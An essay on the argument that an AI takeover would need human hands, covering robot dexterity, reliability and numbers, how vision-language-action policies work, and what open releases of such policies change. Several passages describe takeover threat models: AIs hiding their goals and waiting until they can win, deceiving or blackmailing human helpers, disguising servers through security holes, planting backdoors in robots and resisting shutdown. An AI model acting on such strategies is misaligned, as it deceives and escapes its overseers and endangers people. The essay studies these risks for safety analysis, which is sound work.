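# Open robot policies and the claim that an AI takeover would need human hands

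## The claim that AI would still need human hands

An *AI takeover* is an event in which AI systems gain control over society's main decisions and resources against the wishes of people. Most accounts of how it could happen involve software that plans, writes code, trades and persuades better than people do. A common reply is that this software would still need people to mine copper, repair power lines and replace failed servers, because robots are far worse at such work than language models are at writing. On this view, an AI that turned against people would cut off its own supply of power and chips. The reply relies on the *physical-actuation bottleneck*, the claim that a lack of machines able to do physical work without people limits what an AI can carry out.

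The claim holds only as long as robots lag behind people at physical work. Since 2023, researchers have been adapting the kind of neural network behind chatbots into *robot policies*, models that turn sensor readings, and often a written instruction, into movement commands. Some of these policies are *open*, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, run it and retrain it for a different robot. An AI system, or a person working for one, could also download it.

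### The argument, premise by premise

One of the fullest statements of the argument comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. With a point about leverage that other writers add, the steps are these:

1. AI systems run on chips, electricity and buildings that wear out, and keeping them going takes physical work.
2. Machines cannot do most of that work without people.
3. An AI that killed people, or lost their cooperation, would therefore lose its chips and its power.
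4. An AI with long-term goals must keep running to pursue them, so it has reason to hold back until machines can replace people.
5. Until then, people have time to notice a hostile AI and a way to hurt it.

The claim about physical work is the best supported. AI Impacts points out that the electricity grid is full of parts that break, and that people make and fit the replacements. GPUs, the processors that run most AI, last about five to seven years. Replacing them depends on a supply chain in which only a few firms, scattered across the world, can do each step, and much of the skill is engineers' unwritten knowledge, passed on through apprenticeship. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate what the economy would look like if equivalent chips and robots replaced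 human labour. The result is an economy of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers. Consumer goods and most services nearly vanish, and the jobs left to automate are mostly heavy-industry trades. The headline of Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) suggests that, for now, more AI means more demand for people in those trades.

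The claim about robots can go out of date. In 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote on his site, Understanding AI, that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Fortune describes one exception, a robot that repaired power lines in Wuhan in 2022 in place of a maintenance worker. But it would be much harder for a crew of robots to keep a grid running for a year with nobody there to free the ones that got stuck.

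Dependence on humans would restrain an AI only if it cared about its own future. AI Impacts accepts this, and notes that people sometimes commit murder-suicide. It also considers the objection that a very capable AI could work out how to run chip factories by itself. It replies that the AI might manage this, but without practice it would be risking its whole future on untested skills, and people would find it much easier to spot an AI practising semiconductor manufacture than one with hidden goals.

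That visibility would also give people time to respond. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, people would see an AI building up an ordinary robot workforce and attack it before it was finished. Until the workforce could replace everyone, the AI would also remain vulnerable because of its constant need for electricity. People could exploit this by cutting the grid, but that would do them great harm, and they would have to agree that the danger justified it.

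### Taking control, and lasting afterwards

The claim about dependence covers both whether an AI could take control without robots and whether it could then last without people. The five premises mainly concern the second question. They do not rule out a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working at an AI's direction.

Writers who list what an AI would need to escape human control often leave out a physical body. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the abilities that today's systems would need to improve greatly: planning over long periods without supervision, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting human allies and operating machines remotely.

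Lee has a version of the dependence argument that does apply to taking control. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he argues that inventing a decisive weapon would take years of physical trial and error, much as Edison went through 1,600 materials in search of a lamp filament. An AI would need many helpers for such work, and Lee thinks people will not help unless they understand what they are doing and why. The bottleneck is then a shortage of willing people, and an AI might get their help by paying, deceiving or threatening them. *AI-directed labour*, physical work done by people who follow an AI's instructions, could therefore get round the bottleneck without robots.

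Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, sets a sharper standard for whether AI could last without people. Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI systems so well integrated with mines, factories, power plants and robots that they could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra called this plausible within five to ten years; Lee's median is fifty. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, reached a similar requirement after his team studied how an AI might wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he concludes that the AI would need four things: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was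 doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The last of these matters because killing the survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

### Four parts of the bottleneck

Robots can fall short of replacing people for separate reasons, and progress on one may leave the others unchanged. The evidence covers control software and dexterity, reliability and maintenance, the number of robots, and how quickly more are added.

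Observers disagree about whether software or dexterity is the main thing holding robots back. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra leans towards software and Lee towards hardware, above all the difficulty of matching the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control of force. Better software could make existing robots useful almost at once if software is the main problem, but not if their hands are inadequate. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, is pessimistic despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps many billions, that investors are putting into training. Most people in robotics seem to be pessimistic too, at least about the near future. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* mentions a debate at which 80 per cent of 3,000 attendees who work in robotics said that robots would not replace human workers soon.

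A robot that can do a task may still be too unreliable to work without people. Researchers usually report a *success rate*, the share of attempts at a task that a robot completes. The *time between interventions*, how long a robot works on average before a person must step in, is a better measure of its dependence on people. Suppose a robot attempts one task a minute and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. It fails about once every hundred minutes, and if every failure calls for a person, it cannot be left alone for a shift. Robots also wear out. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days.

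Estimates of how many bodies an AI would need are mostly guesswork. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, while manufacturers produce humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. Lee points out that location matters too. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, a person or machine has to be there. Having more robots can partly make up for having worse ones, and vice versa. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people rebuilt the world's machines with, for example, bigger knobs.

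In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, AI-directed human labour comes first and fully autonomous robot factories follow. The usual measure of speed is the *robot doubling time*, the time an automated economy needs to double its number of robots. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots, with abundant AI to do the thinking, might double in something like one. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which would take sixty years at the first rate and ten at the second. Construction time limits how fast some of this could happen. Manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete, according to Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*.

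### How a vision-language-action model works

Of the four parts, only control software can be copied over the internet. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) identifies the leading approach to handling objects as the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the name to RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that output robot movements as if they were words.

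Take an instruction that *VLAMotor* (2026) uses as its example, "move the cup next to the laptop on the desk", and a robot with two arms and a gripper on each. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is detailed enough to follow the whole process:

1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists photograph the desk. The program joins the images to the instruction and adds a line of text that names the robot, the number of its arms, how many commands it takes per second and how many commands to predict.
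2. A vision-language model, which earlier training on images and text has already equipped to connect "cup" and "next to the laptop" with regions of a picture, encodes all of this as arrays of numbers. Qwen-VLA uses Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model that the same team had released.
3. A smaller network, the *action decoder*, turns those numbers into an *action chunk*, a short run of commands. A single command might state how far to shift the hand in each of three directions, how to turn it and how wide to open the gripper.
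4. The robot carries out the chunk. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats, with the same instruction, until the cup stands beside the laptop.

The decoder's job is the least like anything a chatbot does. Qwen-VLA uses a method called *flow matching*. During training, the program takes a recorded chunk of movements, Y₀, and a block of random numbers of the same size, Y₁, and blends them:

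Y_τ = (1 − τ)·Y₀ + τ·Y₁, with τ between 0 and 1.

The decoder receives the blend, together with the encoded images and instruction, and predicts the difference Y₁ − Y₀, the direction from the real movement towards the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. In use, the decoder starts from pure noise (τ = 1) and takes a few steps in the opposite direction to reach a clean chunk (τ = 0). The method suits movement because a task often has several good solutions. If one operator carries the cup round the left of the laptop and another carries it round the right, a model that averaged the two paths would push the cup into the screen.

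The model sends commands in chunks because it is slow compared with the robot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* reports that π0, a well-known VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, runs once every 500 milliseconds, with at most 100 milliseconds of computing each time. A robot that took 20 commands a second would need a chunk of ten to fill that half-second. If someone nudges the cup in the meantime, the model can't correct for it until its next run. *VGAS* (2026) points out that many VLAs also can't compare several candidate chunks and reject a bad one before the arm moves.

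For a longer job, such as clearing the desk, some systems add a second model as a planner. It breaks the job into basic actions and sends them one at a time to the policy, which produces the movements. A capable language model could be the planner, so an AI that is poor at motor control could still use a downloaded policy.

People supply most of the skill. In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot from a distance while the system records. Here, the person moves the cup beside the laptop many times, with the objects in different places. *LA4VLA* (2026) lists the camera views, the sequence of movements and the written instruction as the contents of each recording, but not touch. Brooks's case against today's humanoids, as summarised by the interviewer of Cotra and Lee, is partly that nobody yet has sensors that could record what a human hand feels.

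*Vision-Language-Action Models* describes how training data grew from tens of thousands of teleoperated episodes to tens of thousands of hours of robot experience, supplemented by human video, simulation and the robots' own attempts. The Qwen team used more than 10,000 hours of public recordings from real robots and over 1,000 hours of its own. It first trained the decoder on text alone, then trained the whole model on the full mixture. Finally, it did *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of a particular robot or task. For physical robots, these examples were the team's own teleoperated recordings. *VGAS* warns that fine-tuning usually needs demonstrations that cover the task well, and that performance can fall sharply when there are only a few. Anyone who downloads a policy for a new robot therefore still has to collect examples, which for now requires people to operate the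 robot.

### What "open" covers, and what would weaken the argument

Releases that developers call open differ in what they contain. The *weights*, the numbers set by training, are the essential part, because they let anyone with a suitable computer run the cup-moving policy and fine-tune it. The *code* is needed to run the model and to repeat the training. The *data* would let an outsider rebuild the model from the start or check what went into it, but it is often only partly available. Much of Qwen-VLA's mixture comes from public collections, but about a fifth is the team's in-house recordings. The *licence* sets the terms on which others may use, change or sell the model. It restrains companies that can be sued, but an AI acting against people's wishes would have little reason to obey it, so the weights matter far more than the licence for takeover arguments.

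Open vision-language models also help robotics, because VLAs are built on such models and benefit directly when they improve. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) attributes this point to the developers of OpenVLA, an early open policy. Openness also makes oversight harder. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that people can use open-source AI models unmonitored and modify them with little oversight. The warning concerns AI models in general, but a robot policy is no easier to recall once copies are circulating.

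An open release could weaken the dependence argument by falsifying its premise that machines cannot do most of the physical work without people. Cotra proposes a strict test of this premise in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She writes that removing every person from farming would cut output by 100 per cent, because the tractors would sit idle. She uses *adequacy* for the first point at which the loss would be less than 100 per cent, when machines can barely keep production going by themselves. For the dependence argument, the relevant sector is AI production: chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power plants. A downloaded policy could not bring about adequacy alone, because it neither adds robots nor repairs them.

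Open policies could also make the premise false sooner. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a LessWrong post, says that AIs that exterminated humans would be committing mass suicide. A commenter agrees that this is probably true today but expects it to stop being true once AI-controlled machines can maintain and extend themselves. If open policies bring that day forward, people will have less time to prepare. Showing that they do would require comparing progress with open policies against what closed laboratories would have achieved anyway, which is harder than showing that an open policy works.

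Human leverage could shrink well before adequacy. Cotra cares less about when the number of people an AI needs reaches zero than about the period when it falls from millions to thousands, because an AI could coerce a few thousand people or find that many who are willing to help.

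## Arguments over whether a takeover requires robots

### Taking control without bodies

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs without bodies might still defeat people if there were enough copies of them. By defeat he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the AIs want to do this and cooperate with one another, and he leaves aside why they would want to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier imagined an AI so much more intelligent than any person that it could out-plan everyone and invent decisive weapons. Karnofsky thinks AIs would be dangerous without that advantage, and the ones he describes can do what a person working remotely at a computer can do.

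Their strength would come from numbers. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one can also run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report in which Cotra estimated how much computing AI would need to match human work. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

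The computing used to create the model would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, which is the central estimate in Cotra's report, the same amount of computing would run only 30 million. Karnofsky chose his figures to fit such AI arriving early, around 2036, and says the report's central assumptions together would give an even larger population.

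These AIs would have no bodies, but they could pay, deceive or blackmail people into helping them, or promise to treat them well afterwards. They could also remotely operate existing robots and military equipment. It would be harder for them to stay switched on, because a company can shut down AIs that run on its own servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. A human ally could rent the building and servers so that the authorities saw a human-owned business. Alternatively, the AIs could exploit security holes to make it look as if a company's servers were still doing the company's work. From a headquarters they could buy more computing power, build factories and develop weapons, until people hesitated to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

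Keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. If human-level AI used only a tiny share of the world's computers, one escaped copy could spread to the rest by hacking them or renting them through an ally. Karnofsky compares this situation to dry tinder everywhere waiting for a spark, an image he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison shows how much they could do with words and money. But people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, out of our reach. The AIs would depend on servers, cooling and electricity that humans maintain, so humans would have much more leverage over them.

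In Understanding AI, Lee objects to this kind of scenario because much of what an AI would need to know to build rockets, chips or weapons is in the heads and private databases of the people who make them. Lee expects each industry to develop its own specialist AI, and doubts that militaries and defence contractors would share what they know with a rogue one. This would be a serious problem for a lone AI that had to do everything itself, but a smaller one for Karnofsky's AIs, which already work throughout the economy and cooperate with each other. Lee and Karnofsky therefore disagree mostly about whether AIs with different owners and training would act together against people. Karnofsky only sets out to show what could happen if they did.

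If they did, he gives a plausible account of how AIs could take control without many robots. The AIs would still rely on people to rent the buildings, install the servers and build the first factories. Robots come later, and people build many of those too, without knowing that the AIs have left themselves backdoors. He doesn't try to show that the AIs could survive if all these people died.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

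Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could last without people. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that such AIs would have to repair, and eventually replace, the power lines, chips and buildings they depend on. They would also have to multiply. For a while they could do this by making their code efficient enough to fit more copies on the same chips. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power stations for them.

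Even AIs able to do this work would be in trouble if the people who build and maintain the power stations died before robots were in place to replace them. Cotra expects the gap between AIs being able to do the work and actually doing it to be short. She thinks that AI companies, chip factories and the makers of their equipment will race to automate themselves once AIs are good enough, and is sceptical that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years.

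Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In her view, they would need to be self-sufficient only if they were to kill everyone.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra adds two thresholds to an earlier one, adequacy. All three depend on how much a sector would produce if people stopped working in it. If people stopped farming, tractors would sit idle and all output would be lost. Without machines, farmers would have to work like medieval peasants, and Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because production depends on both people and machines.

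Cotra uses farming to explain only adequacy, but the example works for all three thresholds:

1. *Adequacy* is when H first falls below 100 per cent. Machines bring in some grain by themselves, perhaps so little that most people would starve.
2. *Parity* is when H falls below M. Suppose the harvest would shrink by 70 per cent without people and by 95 per cent without machines. Farming would then be past parity, even if people were still much better at some jobs, such as treating sick animals.
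3. *Supremacy* is when H falls below zero, so that the harvest would grow if the people left. Cotra's own example is chess. A person playing alongside a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by accepting every move that the program suggests.

Adequacy in one sector is weaker than self-sufficiency, because a farm without farmers might still buy diesel from a refinery full of workers. Cotra partly avoids this problem by treating everything that AI production needs as one sector. Even then, machines might produce too little to replace what wears out. If chips last six years, and losing all the people cuts chip production from a steady level by 99 per cent, the stock of working chips would shrink to about a hundredth of its former size over the next six years. A small population of AIs could keep running on those chips, but only if machines were also replacing the factories,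 power stations and robots as they wore out.

Cotra thinks AI research will cross the thresholds before AI production does. She says AI research is very close to adequacy, the point at which AI agents could make some progress with no human researchers, and may already have passed it. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would depend on an automated military, and Cotra thinks AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

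People might not notice when a sector reached adequacy, because nobody would test it by handing over a farm or a chip factory to machines that could barely run it. This makes adequacy a poor warning sign, even though it is clearly defined.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra said that in the early 2030s AI will probably be better than any human expert at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. She said such AIs could use human physical labour to build robots for themselves, and perhaps within one or two years those robots could do all the work of making more AIs. Cotra thinks this would be a goal whether the AIs had already taken over or people were still in charge of them.

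### The forecasts of Cotra and Lee

In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published a conversation between Cotra and Lee about when AI could sustain itself. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and could happen much sooner. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Both are going by judgement. Lee says his comes from reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which always seem to take longer than he expects. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university campus where a company called Starship delivered lunch with robots, which were boxes on wheels that travelled at four miles an hour. They seemed to work so well that he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say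 exactly why, but he suspects that they needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that the profits were small.

This is decent evidence about how many robots companies will have built by a given date, but weaker evidence about what an AI could do with robots once it was in control, since the AI might not care whether the robots made a profit. Lee's point about repairs would still apply, though.

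Lee's main doubt about robot hardware concerns the hands. Dancing can be easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. The interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested that robot hands might make up for their poor sense of touch by combining several kinds of sensor, just as self-driving cars add lidar and radar because cameras can't do everything a human eye does. Lee replied that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Similarly, hands made of steel and plastic might always be worse at some tasks than hands that can heal.

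Cotra thinks software is probably the bigger obstacle, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars, but she is unsure about hands. She wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If they could, the remaining problem would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody knows how, more production might not help.

Once someone has a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, Lee thinks it would take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired copies. Cotra asked whether, if production of good robots were doubling every year, he would extrapolate the trend as people do with solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production is growing, but said this wouldn't help if an elbow motor wore out every week.

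The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 20 million, and they will pass 100 million about three years later. If each robot lasts a year, about 10 million will be working after ten years. If each lasts a week and nobody can repair it, fewer than 200,000 will be working then. Even with durable robots, Cotra's forecast would require faster growth than this, fewer robots than Lee has in mind, or a different technology.

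Lee's examples of scattered work include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect fibre. A robot could do 99 per cent of many such jobs, but a person would have to be there for the rest. He expects companies to keep finding it cheaper to combine a simple specialised robot with a person who carries the parts or repairs the robot when it breaks.

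Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the odd jobs. She points out that arithmetic and chess needed specialised programs, but AI companies then automated coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training on a very broad range of text. She thinks the same could happen with physical work. One weakness in the comparison is that people had already written the text, while most physical jobs leave no similar record, which is why robot training depends so much on teleoperation.

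**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra argues that AIs might manage better. Automating this work is profitable, so companies would by then have trained AI systems on it, and the AIs might also be clever enough to learn a new job from textbooks and trial and error.

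Collier and Lee disagreed about how profitable it would be to replace chip factory workers. Lee wondered why it would be worth so much if the machines ran no faster without them. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't keep up with demand. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but thought the shortage might be of experts rather than manual workers. That would be a reason to train AI on what the experts know, which Cotra expects companies to do. Her other argument depends more on how many machines the AIs have. AIs with plenty of spare machines could get by doing a job badly at first. If they had to learn chipmaking after everyone had died, they would be practising on a limited number of machines while their existing chips wore out.

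Cotra and Lee agree about much of the evidence that would change their minds. Lee would move towards Cotra's view if humanoids became cheaper, easier to repair and more common faster than he expects, even if their hands were still poor. Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if robots of any kind failed to take over more of the work behind AI. They would disagree if specialised robots improved but humanoids stayed rare. Lee would conclude that people were still essential, while Cotra would still count every job that machines took over.

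### How many people an AI would still need

Lee's median estimate of fifty years is for an AI that doesn't need people. He thinks a society run by an AI could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. In the version he and Cotra discussed, people wearing cameras and earpieces would do the work of the missing robots, following exact instructions from an AI that supplies much of the expertise. Researchers have begun to test how well language models can guide people through physical tasks.

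Lee hopes that nobody would put up with this, and describes it only as possible in theory. It is still an important concession, because his arguments about hands and elbow motors concern machines and do not apply to an AI that has willing human helpers.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, alongside millions of robots that did most of the work. Lee thought sustaining such a society would take tens of millions of people, though he was later unsure whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He pointed out that if a thousand bodies were enough, an AI could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

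Cotra proposes tracking this number over time. Researchers would count the people and machines at each step of keeping AI running, from mines and power plants to chip factories. They could then ask how many people could die tomorrow without affecting the AIs. Nobody seems to have made this count, so her figure of tens of millions for today's AI systems is a guess.

The number of people needed determines how much of humanity an AI would have to win over. If it needed 30 million people, it would have to persuade, pay or threaten about one in every 270 people alive, but if it needed 8,000, only one in a million. Almost any cause can attract one person in a million, and an AI could monitor 8,000 people much more easily than 30 million. This is why Cotra cares most about the fall from millions to thousands.

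Cotra also asks how much special expertise the remaining people would need. Chip engineers would be harder to replace than people who only had to follow instructions, so a few hundred out of 8,000 engineers could do a lot of damage by refusing to work. Lee's scattered jobs cause a similar problem. If an essential mine has a staff of twelve, the AI needs people who can get to that mine, and volunteers on another continent are of little use. A few thousand people could therefore still have some leverage over an AI that needed only them, but everyone else would have lost theirs.

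### The supply-chain objection and four replies

The supply-chain objection applies the dependence argument to an attack, holding that an AI that wrecked the human economy would lose what kept it running. This is a strong argument against sudden extinction, and Vermeer's figures in Scientific American make it stronger. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The AI would have to track down isolated communities while the economy that supported it was collapsing. Vermeer also considered a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, which could make the planet uninhabitable. Producing that much would take a large, working chemical industry and people or robots to run it.

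An AI could kill people without using robots. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a superintelligent AI releases a highly transmissible virus that seems mild. Releasing a virus takes far less physical work than fighting a war, but the AI would still need people or machines to run the power plants afterwards.

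An AI could wait before attempting a takeover, as the dependence argument expects. In Karnofsky's story on Cold Takes, the AIs behave well for most of the story, while people build more of them and give them more to control because it is profitable. The AIs wait until they can win, as rebels avoid a doomed uprising. Waiting would solve the supply-chain problem, but the AI's developers might discover its goals or replace it with a newer model that had different ones. It would also give people more time, although they may not use it well if all they can see is AIs doing useful work. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that people could watch for signs of an AI trying to become more self-sufficient.

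**Keeping people at work.** An AI that wanted control could take over the institutions that direct people's work without disrupting the work itself, as leaders of successful coups usually try to do. The AI would still depend on people, who could strike or sabotage its equipment. Lee's claim that people won't help with work they don't understand is plausible for inventing a new weapon, which takes initiative and many kinds of expertise. It is less plausible for routine work. People who repair power lines keep the electricity on for everyone who uses the grid, whether or not they approve of those users. Keeping people at work therefore makes the supply chain a much weaker reason to think that an AI could not take control, but it doesn't help an AI last without people.

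The AIs might also need less of the supply chain than the world uses now. Suppose a very capable AI could run on a single chip with its own solar panel, and had a few robots that could collect more chips and panels and repair each other. It could keep running for years on salvaged equipment, even after the grid failed, while slowly learning to make replacements. Its chip factories could be crude and slow because they would have no competitors. This argument addresses how AIs could keep running without people, and it depends on AIs that need very little computing power and robots that can keep each other working. Without them, the AIs would shut down when the grid failed.

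An AI might instead develop a technology that made robots unnecessary, a possibility Cotra and Lee also discussed. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produced small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She thinks these might even arrive before robots good enough to replace people. Elsewhere she mentions bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone could design one to run an AI, or do so quickly.

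Bostrom had described a more dramatic version, in which an AI secretly spreads microscopic factories around the world and has them all produce nerve gas or tiny flying robots at the same moment. Lee's point about trial and error applies here too. In Understanding AI he adds that it is unclear whether such machines are physically possible, and that making them would probably take equipment as complex as the machines that make advanced chips. When Lee put this to him, Bostrom admitted that it was a challenge, but said that a more intelligent designer would need fewer experiments. Such a designer, he said, could replace a structure that required exact measurements with one that tolerated errors, like Lego bricks that click into place.

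That could reduce the number of experiments, but it is hard to see how it could eliminate them, since the AI would still have to find out which designs tolerated errors. Early experiments would also need people or robots in a laboratory. If the technology worked, it could give the AI both a weapon and a way to survive without people, and the number of humanoid robots would no longer matter much. Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on this. Lee doesn't rule it out either, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

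## What releasing robot policies openly changes

To survive without people, an AI would need robots and something to control them, unless it could invent a replacement for robots. It could download an open policy, pay for access to a closed one, steal one or train its own. Open release matters if downloading is quicker, cheaper or harder to notice than the alternatives.

### Four releases and what they leave out

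Physical Intelligence (2025) released the code and weights of π0 in February 2025, and later added an improved model, π0.5, to the same repository. The first release contained a general model, versions fine-tuned for a few tasks on common research robots, and code for running and retraining them. The company did not list its own robot recordings among the contents. In its tests, π0 learned a variety of tasks from 1 to 20 hours of recordings from a particular robot. But the company had developed π0 for its own robots, and warned that the model "may or may not work for you".

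Physical Intelligence says its models need a little over 8 GB of graphics memory to run and 22.5 GB for a light form of fine-tuning, which one high-end gaming card can provide. Retraining all the weights takes more than 70 GB, which requires a data-centre processor. According to *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, Physical Intelligence did not release the part of π0.5 that chooses the next subtask. A language model acting as planner could fill that gap.

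In April, NVIDIA (2026) released an early version of GR00T N1.7, a policy for humanoid robots. The company trained it partly on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people at work, which is easier to collect than teleoperated recordings. NVIDIA lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use, in its developer guide, but a user called hrayo712 asked in *License not Apache 2.0* why the page with the weights named the company's own licence instead. Commercial use seems to be allowed either way.

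The guide also shows how much work remains after the download. In its example, a simulated humanoid moves an apple onto a plate on the same shelf. For this one task, NVIDIA recorded 400 demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset over several sessions, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. It then fine-tuned the policy on one processor. The sample result is a single successful attempt, and the guide recommends 100 or 1,000 for a reliable estimate of performance.

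Xiaomi (2026), the Chinese electronics company, announced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in July. It trained the model on 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded without a robot, and then on real robot data that included over 7,200 hours from homes. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need fifty years to record the 100,000 hours. In the company's own tests, the model learned tasks such as refilling a printer from an average of under ten hours of demonstrations per task. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes the open release in August as covering everything from training on real robots to deployment, with code for the benchmarks. TechNode's list of the contents doesn't include the 100,000 hours of recordings.

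The fourth release, Alibaba's model, uses one decoder for many kinds of robot. *Qwen-VLA* describes a shared format for movements, in which a robot with fewer joints leaves some channels empty. An AI with several kinds of second-hand arm could therefore use one model for all of them, though it would probably still need to collect examples from each kind.

None of these downloads includes a robot, spare parts or safety engineering. Benjamin Alt, Laurie Burns-Mill and Andrew Nelson, who are setting up a safety lab for AI that acts in the physical world, write that most robot work involving contact currently requires fences or similar equipment. An AI that didn't care about injuring people could leave out the fences, but it would still have to test its robots, because a clumsy arm in a chip factory would break the machines the AI depended on.

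### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed policy on its own servers can see the camera images and instructions that customers send, and can cut a customer off. It can do neither when people run the policy themselves. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (*RoboColosseum*, 2026) ran some of the policies in their robot trials on a laptop with a high-end graphics card. An AI's human helper could run a policy this way in a rented workshop with no internet connection.

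Deleting Physical Intelligence's repository would change little, because people could still use and share the copies of π0.5 they already have. Hugging Face counted 21,342 downloads of its own version of the model in one month and listed 328 models that users had fine-tuned from it. Some of those downloads will have been repeats, but one remaining copy would be enough for people to keep sharing the model.

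Users can also improve their copies. A team at Xiaomi built a separate model that generates images and video of robots at work, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* reports that this model raised π0.5's success rate in unfamiliar conditions from 36.9 to 63.2 per cent. A policy that seems too weak to matter at release may improve, so anyone deciding whether to publish one has to guess how much better others could make it.

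The difference between open and closed policies is smaller for robots than for chatbots. An open robot policy would be impossible to withdraw, but a closed one running in ten thousand robots would also be hard to withdraw. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson point out that shutting down or changing a fleet of robots may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and people's homes. Keeping every robot permanently connected would make this easier but would create security and privacy problems. They also expect part of the AI to run close to the robot, because movement needs quick responses. If that part runs on the robot itself, anyone who has the robot can try to copy it.

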